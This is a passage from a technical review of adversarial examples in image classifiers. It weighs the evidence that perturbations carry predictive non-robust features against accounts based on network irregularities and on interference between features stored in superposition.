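3. Run PGD on the source network to find an image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that it classifies as $t$. For CIFAR-10 they used an L2 limit of 0.5 and 100 steps.
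4. Store the perturbed image with the label $t$.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs alone, and test it on ordinary test images with correct labels.

To a person, the new set looks mislabelled. A photograph of a cat might be labelled "deer". In the random-label version, each target was drawn at random, so the visible content of an image gives almost no information about its label. In the shifted-label version, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". This version is the harder test because the visible content predicts the training labels perfectly, so a network that relied on that content would call real cats deer and get almost every test image wrong.

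| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Results on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine groups of animals, are harder to judge because more than half of the ImageNet categories it draws on are breeds of dog. The CIFAR-10 results would be very improbable if these perturbations exploited only accidents in the source network, since such accidents wouldn't help another network classify new photographs.

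The two-input task shows how a network can learn from labels that are all wrong. Suppose an attacker shifts the fine input of every example by 0.3 towards the opposite class and then relabels the example as that class. Under the new labels, the coarse input points to the wrong class and the fine input to the right one. The best classifier for the altered data gets 67% of the original examples right. If the shift is 0.2, the two inputs cancel and it gets 50%. Accuracy after shifted-label training therefore reflects whether the network relies more on visible or brittle patterns, which depends partly on the size of the attack. Toy tasks like this can mislead, though. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on one of them a classifier can reach perfect accuracy from data that are almost entirely mislabelled, which does not happen with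 CIFAR-10.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with a robust source network, one trained on adversarial perturbations so that small changes fool it less often. Small perturbations made using such a network should therefore contain few patterns of the target class. After shifted-label training, the new network gave the correct class for 5.8% of real test images and the shifted class for 65.5%. With an ordinary source network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%. The procedure therefore produces good accuracy only when small changes can fool the source network.

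In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version on five sets of medical images, and the networks scored well above chance on all five. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

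### Visible patterns can leak into random-label sets

The random-label results have a weakness, because the attack can make robust features slightly predictive of the random labels. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Among images with the random label "cat", real cats now score 1.1 and dogs −0.9, an average of 0.1. Among images with the label "dog", the average is −0.1. A new network could learn this faint correlation, even though the attack hasn't reversed the feature in any image. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and cites the problem as one reason for also making the shifted-label set.

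Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features could contribute to accuracy on real images. Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier, verified mathematically that they were robust, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. It scored 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 images after random-label training and 6.8% after shifted-label training. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so these ten features could account for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. More complex robust features might account for more. The 6.8% is below chance, as expected if robust features lead the classifier to predict the wrong class.

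The shifted-label experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that the perturbations contain features. Mouton and colleagues report results only for random targets, so leakage could explain some of their networks' accuracy on medical images.

### Problems with the definition

Goh gives two ways to build a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. One combines many fragile features, each weakly linked to the label, into a single feature with a stronger link. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile one unrelated to the label. In the two-input task, we could add a third input of pure noise with a very small variance, scale it up, and average it with the coarse input. The resulting feature would still correlate with the label because of the coarse input, and a tiny change to the noise would reverse it,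 even though the predictive part of the feature is robust.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that mixtures can't explain why test accuracy didn't collapse in the shifted-label experiment. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the noise. The useful part would stay attached to the original class, so the new network would learn to link it with the wrong label, and test accuracy would collapse.

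Nakkiran (2019) raises a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same values on all real data and differs only away from it. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features, so their existence is not evidence about any particular dataset. The objection seems right about the formal definition, but it does not undermine the retraining results, because a new network cannot learn anything about real photographs from a function that merely behaves badly away from the data.

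### Perturbations that contain nothing to learn

Nakkiran also showed that a different search finds perturbations with no detectable class information. Ordinary PGD, in pushing an image towards the target class, may add patterns that belong to that class. Turning a dog into an aeroplane might make the image bluer, for example, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_i$ from different random starts and searched for changes that would fool the attacked network $f$ while these ten kept the original answer. With $k$ counting the steps, the update is

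$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^k - \alpha\left(\nabla_x L(f, x^k, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_x L(f_i, x^k, y)\right)\right).$$

The perturbations still fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely fooled a new network that had not been used in the search. Nakkiran then built shifted-label sets from both kinds of perturbation and trained new networks on them.

| Limit and search | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | After shifted-label training: correct class on real test images | After shifted-label training: shifted class |
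|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's search | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's search | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

New networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations ignored them and learned the visible content, so their accuracy on correct labels was below chance. Crawford and colleagues replicated this result, with accuracies of 7.8% for the shifted-label version and 11.3% for the random-label version. The irregularity reading therefore describes a real kind of flip, and a common one, because almost every image has a perturbation of this kind within the usual limits.

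The added term also strengthens the evidence for the original class, as measured by the ten networks, and the training set pairs that evidence with the shifted label. This slightly confounds the test because it makes a new network more likely to learn the shift. The effect probably doesn't matter much, because the perturbations' failure to transfer is independent evidence that they contain little that other networks use.

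Engstrom and colleagues point out that their network in the original experiment followed the perturbations more often than the visible content, 43.7% against 16.2%, and argue that mere leakage of brittle patterns into the images wouldn't produce this preference. The table shows the opposite preference, 23.7% against 40.4%, for Nakkiran's network trained on ordinary PGD perturbations under the L-infinity limit. The brittle patterns were learnable in both experiments, but whether a network prefers them depends on the attack and the training details.

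### Brittleness from label noise

Nakkiran's black-and-white task shows that a network can become brittle even when the data contain no obviously brittle pattern. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black (every pixel −1) or all white (every pixel +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. The label gives the colour, but 10% of labels are wrong. A classifier that adds up the pixels would withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its output on almost every test image.

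A network that stopped training after one pass through the data was robust, which suggests that the brittleness came from later training. That training had to fit roughly 1,000 wrongly labelled images, which differ from correctly labelled ones only in their pixel noise. Memorising such exceptions takes steep slopes, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law. The pixel noise is also essential, because without it all the black images would be identical and no network could memorise the exceptions.

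Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, looked for the same cause, label noise, in real data. They found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR, and robust networks failed to fit some of these examples, as we'd expect if fitting them reduces robustness. But removing the wrong labels wasn't enough to make a network robust, so label noise is evidently one of several causes of brittleness in real image sets.

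Engstrom and colleagues accept both of Nakkiran's demonstrations and add that they never meant to present the dataset as the only cause of adversarial examples. They claim that fixing bugs of the kind Nakkiran demonstrated would leave the non-robust features in place, so networks would remain vulnerable. The experiments so far support that narrower claim.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019) objects in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a new network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with the wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the real test set.

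Wallace ran a version with two unrelated datasets, using a network trained to classify handwritten digits to label photographs of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these incorrect labels then classified real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concludes that training on the mislabelled data indirectly copies the original network, a process machine-learning researchers call distillation. On this view, the perturbations in the shifted-label experiment are another way of distilling a network.

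Engstrom and colleagues reply that their results hold when the new network has a different architecture, so it must be copying features rather than weights. They argue that those features wouldn't classify new images unless they were predictive. In their example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and a new network trained on this mistake learns the same crude but useful rule. They also argue that agreement with the attacked network's outputs isn't enough for a new network to learn about the real classes, because Nakkiran's perturbations agree with those outputs just as well, yet a network trained on them learns nothing about the real classes.

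The reply successfully defends the main claim, but Wallace's clothes experiment limits what we can conclude about individual images. The new network learns how the old one responds from information spread over thousands of examples, even though no single dress plausibly contains the pattern of an 8. Similarly, the shifted-label result shows that PGD perturbations collectively reveal predictive rules the source network uses, but not that each perturbation looks like something in real images of the target class.

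Later theory explains how perturbations can carry so much information about classes. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) proves that for networks with one hidden layer, trained on perpendicular examples, even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class information to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) does not require the examples to be perpendicular. It proves that, for any data distribution, sufficiently wide networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples make the same predictions as networks trained on the correctly labelled originals.

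That generality is a reason for caution, because if the original labels were random, a new network that agreed with the original would only be reproducing what the original had memorised. Vardi and colleagues' signed sum of randomly labelled examples illustrates how this could happen. Only accuracy on fresh, correctly labelled images shows that the copied information is useful. The new networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments achieved this. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a stricter test because it is a newer set with a slightly different mix of images. The networks scored 55% after random-label training and 44% after shifted-label training.

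### Filtering out the brittle patterns

If non-robust features cause brittleness, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried to make such data by keeping only what a robust network responds to:

1. Train a robust network, and let $g(x)$ be its activations in the last layer before the logits.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, draw an unrelated training image as a starting point.
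3. Change the starting image by gradient descent until its activations match those of $x$, that is, minimise $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ over $x_r$. For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps.
4. Store the result $x_r$ with the label $y$, and train a new network on this robustified set in the ordinary way.

Because the starting image has nothing to do with the label, any pattern the robust network ignores should be useless for predicting it. As a control, they made another set in the same way from an ordinary network. This table gives accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set, with and without L2 attacks:

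| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| On adversarial perturbations, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so a network's brittleness after ordinary training depends partly on the dataset. But 48.2% is still far below 82.5%, and later tests showed further weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Accuracy was 18.9% at an L2 limit of 0.5, close to the original result, but only 12.4% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Part of the robustness came from routine data augmentation. Without randomly flipped and cropped training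 images, accuracy under the L2 attack fell to 8.2%.

Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the data aren't the only source of brittleness. Crawford and colleagues found the same gap (2.0% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on perturbations) but explain it differently. Most successful attacks on their robustified network used patterns that other networks also respond to, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again. They argue that robust features partly consist of non-robust ones, which a network can pick out during ordinary training on robustified images. If so, the filter didn't remove the non-robust features, and the experiment is weaker evidence about the cause of brittleness than the mislabelled sets are.

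### Training without labels

Their main experiment led Li and colleagues to doubt that non-robust features are real features at all. They reasoned that a truly useful pattern should help a network whatever its training task, whereas a meaningless mark that someone had planted in the images could help only with predicting labels. They compared ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels:

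- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from an image.

They trained networks by all four methods on the robustified set and on a non-robust set like the control set above. To score the self-supervised networks, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and divided its test accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For contrastive learning, the ratios were 0.791 and 0.433, whereas the two kinds of features had looked almost equally useful under supervised training.

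The reverse experiment gave a similar result. They extracted brittle patterns from the self-supervised networks and trained new networks on those, starting from random noise instead of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the new networks' test accuracy was highest when they used the method the patterns came from:

| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
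| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

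This is good evidence that non-robust features are less general than features like ears and tails. But the feature reading only requires non-robust features to predict labels, and this evidence doesn't show that they fail to. We might also expect low scores even if the patterns are real, because the visible content in the non-robust set comes from an unrelated image and the predictive pattern is tiny. Encoding that pattern barely helps a network fill in missing patches, but a network trained to predict the label has nothing better to use.

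The attack also accounts for part of the poor transfer. When Li and colleagues attacked the usual contrastive objective, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simplified attack, which pushed the activations away from those of the clean image, reduced it to 33.2%, and a direct attack on classification reduced it to 0.8%. They accept that the distinction between training methods isn't absolute.

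### Brittle patterns in unaltered photographs

Perturbation experiments don't show how brittle patterns affect a network's performance on ordinary inputs. Mouton and colleagues compared a robust network with an ordinary one on tissue slides. The robust network was less accurate on clean images (76.1% against 88.6%) but more accurate when the images were blurred, compressed or otherwise corrupted (45.8% against 24.9%). The patterns help as long as new images closely resemble the training data. Both results fit the feature reading, although training on perturbations changes more about a network than its use of these patterns.

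Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for individual photographs whose fine patterns mislead a network. Of 50,000 ImageNet images, 10.0% were classified correctly only by an ordinary ResNet-50 and 4.3% only by a robust one. Filtering out fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of that 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine patterns had been pulling the network towards the wrong class. However, the test is biased towards this conclusion because they selected images that the network got wrong, so any change to those images could only raise its score.

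They also pasted the fine detail of these photographs onto others. The network gave the altered photographs the same wrong answer in 0.17% of cases, barely more than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. So natural fine detail seems to mislead the network only in combination with the rest of its own image, unlike PGD perturbations, which keep much of their effect when the network changes. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the misleading group but added a similar number of new ones. Many of the misleading photographs may just be near the decision boundary.

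### Which kind of perturbation an attack finds

Researchers can sort perturbations by how well they transfer, without training a new network on each kind. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted-label dataset made from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they barely transfer and networks learn almost nothing from them. This correlation between learning and transfer is better evidence for the feature reading than transfer alone, which the interference reading can also explain.

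Crawford and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starts, and compared the four networks' average output before and after each perturbation. They then divided this change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks see as big a change as between two real classes, while a score near 0 means that the weakness is peculiar to the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1:

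| L-infinity limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Small attacks mostly find irregularities, and larger ones mostly find patterns that other networks share. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' early result that the smallest perturbations rarely transferred to other networks, while slightly larger ones often did. Sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly, removed many of the irregularities. The perturbation needed to manipulate shared patterns averaged 0.013 per pixel with or without it. That the two weaknesses respond differently to this training is further evidence that they are distinct.

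A low score is strong evidence of an irregularity, but a high score is weaker evidence of a useful pattern. All five networks had the same architecture and training images, so they could share a quirk that comes from either. Retraining partly addresses this problem because it uses test images that none of the networks trained on.

The search method matters as much as the size. At 8/255, almost none of Crawford and colleagues' PGD attacks were irregularities, yet Nakkiran's search at the same limit found non-transferring perturbations for 98.6% of images. So the same photograph usually has both kinds of perturbation within that limit. PGD tends to find the predictive kind, probably because training has shaped the network's slopes around predictive patterns.

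A researcher who wants to interpret a particular label flip therefore has to test the perturbation itself. Crawford and colleagues found that the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training distinguish ordinary PGD examples from non-transferring ones quite well. Ordinary examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after these changes, compared with 3.9% for non-transferring examples, 85.7% of which returned to the correct label.

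## Interference between features that share dimensions

The retraining experiments show that many perturbations contain patterns that help to classify real images, but they do not explain why such a faint pattern can outweigh everything else in the picture. According to the interference interpretation, this happens because the directions in which a network stores its features overlap.

### How overlap gets into a readout

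Suppose a layer's activations consist of $m$ numbers, and the network uses them to store $k$ features. Feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and an input that contains the feature to degree $a_i$ adds $a_i v_i$ to the activations:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_i.$$

A later layer reads feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

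The first term is the correct value, and the sum is the interference. Every other feature contributes its activation times its overlap with feature $j$, where overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions. The overlap is zero only if the directions are perpendicular. At most $m$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $m$ dimensions, so a network with more features than dimensions can't avoid some interference.

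Superposition can still be useful if the features are sparse (absent from most inputs). Suppose feature $j$ overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, and the next layer ignores readouts below 0.2. On an ordinary input with three of the others fully active, the interference is 0.15 and the threshold removes it. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 each produces interference of 0.25, which exceeds the threshold. Gorton and Lewis make the same point about compressed sensing, the mathematics of how sparse signals survive compression. Its guarantees hold with high probability against random disturbances, so they don't cover disturbances chosen by an attacker.

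We can also calculate how much the overlap helps. If the attacker may change the features by a total L2 distance of $\varepsilon$, the best plan is to change each one in proportion to its overlap with feature $j$. The readout then shifts by

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2},$$

where feature $j$ itself contributes 1 to the sum. With perpendicular directions the shift is just $\varepsilon$. With $k$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the sum averages at least $k/m$ over all the features, so storing 100 features in 25 dimensions at least doubles the shift for a typical feature. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account also adds up small effects, but it doesn't explain why evidence unrelated to an answer should affect that answer's score in the first place.

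### A flip among five classes

For example, a network might use only two activations to identify which of five classes, A to E, has the most evidence in its favour. It spaces the five class directions 72 degrees apart around a circle, so the cosine similarity is 0.31 between neighbouring directions and −0.81 between all other pairs. The network computes each class's logit by projecting the activations onto that class's direction.

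The input has evidence of 1.0 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for each of the others. An attacker who wants the answer B can change the evidence by an L2 distance of 0.15. The best perturbation is proportional to each class's overlap with B minus its overlap with A:

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
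| C | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.44 | −0.22 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.11 | −0.33 |

A still has by far the most evidence, but the network now outputs B. The largest changes are to C and E, which seem irrelevant to a choice between A and B. C lies next to B and almost opposite A, so each unit of evidence for C raises B's logit by 0.31 and lowers A's by 0.81, a gain of 1.12 for B relative to A. A unit of evidence for B raises B's logit relative to A's by only 0.69, because it also raises A's logit. C and E account for 72% of the shift. D is equally far from A and B, so changing it would use part of the budget without moving B relative to A.

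If the five directions were perpendicular, the attacker's best option would be to move A and B towards each other, to 0.89 and 0.81, and the network would still answer A. Flipping the answer would take a distance of 0.21, at which point the evidence for A and B is equal and the correct answer is about to change too. With the overlapping directions, a distance of 0.11 is enough. Fewer than 5% of random perturbations of length 0.15 would flip this input.

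### Small networks in which superposition can be varied

The circle of five comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. The reconstruction is

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is a feature's direction, and negative values in $b$ act as thresholds. Given five features, two dimensions and inputs in which most features were present, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

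Elhage and colleagues then attacked networks of this type with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. This may be because, for directions of length 1, the sum under the square root in the formula for the attacker's shift equals their measure of how many features share a feature's dimension. In the pentagon, this sum is 2.5 for every feature.

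Elhage and colleagues add that this weakness could persist even with unlimited training data, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features however many examples there are. This distinguishes it from the weakness described by the irregularity reading, and from the adversarial examples of Gilmer and colleagues' two-spheres network, which disappeared when the network had unlimited data. But Elhage and colleagues hesitate to extend the result to real networks, because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

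Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability each affect the other, using networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the first experiment, they trained 30 networks on inputs of varying sparsity, which changes how much superposition a network uses. Vulnerability to a gradient attack rose with the number of features the network represented per dimension. The sparsity of the test inputs also changed, which confounds the comparison, though they argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it.

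The second experiment used networks trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. These robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity. In the pair whose overlaps were plotted, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that, in these toy networks, changing either superposition or brittleness changes the other in the same direction.

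Vulnerability to adversarial attacks must depend on how the feature directions are arranged, as well as on the amount of superposition. It dipped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their number of features per dimension.

The toy networks are also unusually easy to attack because their inputs are the features themselves, so an attacker can raise C and lower E directly. Someone attacking an image classifier can only change pixels, and there may be no small change to the pixels that produces the required combination of features.

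### Indirect signs in ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis tested a real image classifier, using versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with perturbations of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they could not measure superposition directly. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy. A network with more superposition has more features for the autoencoder's dictionary to capture and more of them active at once, so the error should be higher.

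The reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks when the autoencoders used the same number of features per input. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that training on perturbations reduces superposition, and write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. Another possible explanation is that the robust networks had less to represent, because training on perturbations discourages a network from using non-robust features. If the activations then also varied in fewer directions, the remaining features could overlap as much as before and still be easier to reconstruct. This explanation predicts the lower error about as well as reduced superposition does.

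The experiment also tests only one direction of the relationship. Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition in ResNet-18 and see whether the network became more robust, and the claim that superposition causes adversarial examples needs that test.

They did find a change inside the network when it was under attack. The table gives the average number of dictionary features active on 100,000 images per condition:

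| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean images | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The original plot of these ratios exaggerated the gap between clean and adversarial images because of a bug, which Gorton and Lewis fixed on 15 September 2025. In the corrected version, PGD multiplies the number of active features in the last stage by 2.8.

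The increase in active features under PGD fits the interference explanation, since an attack that works through many unrelated features should activate more of them. But the single-step attack barely changes the number of active features in stage 4. If it also changed many answers, a large increase in active features isn't necessary to change an answer. And because the autoencoders learned their dictionaries from ordinary activations, they may need more entries to reconstruct any unusual activation, whether or not interference produced it.

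### Predicting the perturbation from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues used a task like the five-class example because it let them check exactly whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer, which image experiments usually don't do. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute it after every perturbation and count a change in the network's prediction only if the correct answer had stayed the same.

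Their network turns an input $x$ into $m$ activations with a matrix $W_e$, then reads out $k$ logits along the directions $w_1, \dots, w_k$. To raise the logit of class $t$ relative to class $s$ as much as possible within an L2 limit, the attacker should use

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The perturbation changes the difference between the two logits by $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e \delta$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along $W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$. When the network writes and reads each class along the same direction, the change to class $i$'s evidence is proportional to $w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. The table for the five classes uses this expression.

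PGD found almost the same perturbations without using the formula. The cosine between PGD's perturbations and the formula's (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random directions, it was 0.00. Versions of the two larger networks with ReLU and thresholds gave the same results.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits and PGD follows gradients. They should agree closely in any linear network, with or without superposition. Attacks that don't use exact gradients provide a more informative test. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, an attack that estimates gradients from trial changes reached a cosine of 0.79, and a random search reached 0.55.

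The best evidence comes from changing the amount of compression. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Any perturbation that flipped the answer also changed the correct answer. Stevinson and colleagues then varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
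|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy with one class per dimension is below 100% even though no attack counted as a success, presumably because of ordinary errors and inputs whose correct answer changed. Adding classes also brings the runner-up closer to the winner, but this cannot be the whole explanation for the drop in accuracy, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with only eight classes in two dimensions.

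In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class, much as the attack on A did not change D.

Which features an attack uses depends on their directions as well as the number of dimensions they share. Suppose three classes are represented as directions in two dimensions, with the first two at right angles. If the third points halfway between them, an attack that moves an input from the first class to the second leaves the evidence for the third unchanged. If the third direction is rotated by 90 degrees, so that it overlaps with the first class but points partly away from the second, the same attack changes the evidence for the third class more than for either of the others.

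### Why the perturbations transfer

Two networks can be vulnerable to the same perturbations without having similar activations. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of the other's, the overlaps between features are the same, and so are the most effective perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues predicted that the transfer of perturbations between networks would depend on whether the training data force separate networks into the same arrangement of features.

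Networks were trained from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the inputs for different classes were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. In the third dataset, the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together. This left almost no freedom in how to arrange the features, and 98% of attacks transferred.

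The training data determine which features a network stores close together, so two networks trained on similar data can share a weakness even if the pattern an attack adds doesn't help predict the label. Transfer alone is therefore not enough to show whether an attack exploits interference between features or a predictive feature.

Retraining does better, as we would expect from the five-class example. Suppose an attacker picks target classes at random, and we average all the perturbations aimed at B. The parts that depend on the original class cancel, and the average is proportional to 1 for B, 0.31 for A and C, and −0.81 for D and E. These are the weights the attacked network uses to compute B's logit. A new linear classifier could learn these averages and would then classify inputs much as the attacked network does, getting most ordinary ones right. Interference can therefore explain the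 success of Ilyas and colleagues' random-label experiment.

The result is different with shifted labels, where the attacker pushes every A input towards B and labels it B. The strong evidence for A outweighs the small increase in evidence for B, so the new classifier learns to label A inputs as B. Yet Ilyas and colleagues' shifted-label networks classified real CIFAR-10 images far better than chance. For that to happen, the network must also have learned faint patterns that predict the class, as in the feature reading. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". That may be right, but it also relies on useful patterns, and they didn't test it by retraining.

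### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic architecture as language models. Just before the logits they inserted a bottleneck, a layer with as few as 2 activations for CIFAR-10's ten classes. For each successful attack they computed two profiles:

- The latent profile is the overlap of each class's direction with the difference between the target's direction and the source's. It depends only on the last layer's weights.
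- The input profile measures how far the pixel perturbation pushes towards each class, using the slopes of that class's logit with respect to the pixels.

They left out the source and target classes, which would match automatically. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between the profiles fell as the bottleneck widened, while accuracy under attack hardly changed:

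| CIFAR-10, bottleneck width | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of the two profiles | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack (2/255 per pixel) | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell less, from 0.61 to 0.34. It also fell for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 to 0.33, although the network's clean accuracy never dropped below 94%, so poor classification doesn't explain the trend.

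Part of the correlation follows from the chain rule. Each logit is computed from the bottleneck activations, so its gradient with respect to the pixels depends on the same class directions that define the latent profile. With only two activations between the pixels and the ten logits, the profiles are almost bound to be similar. The result still shows that overlaps in the last layer shape the attack's side effects on other classes, and that these effects become harder to predict as the overlaps shrink.

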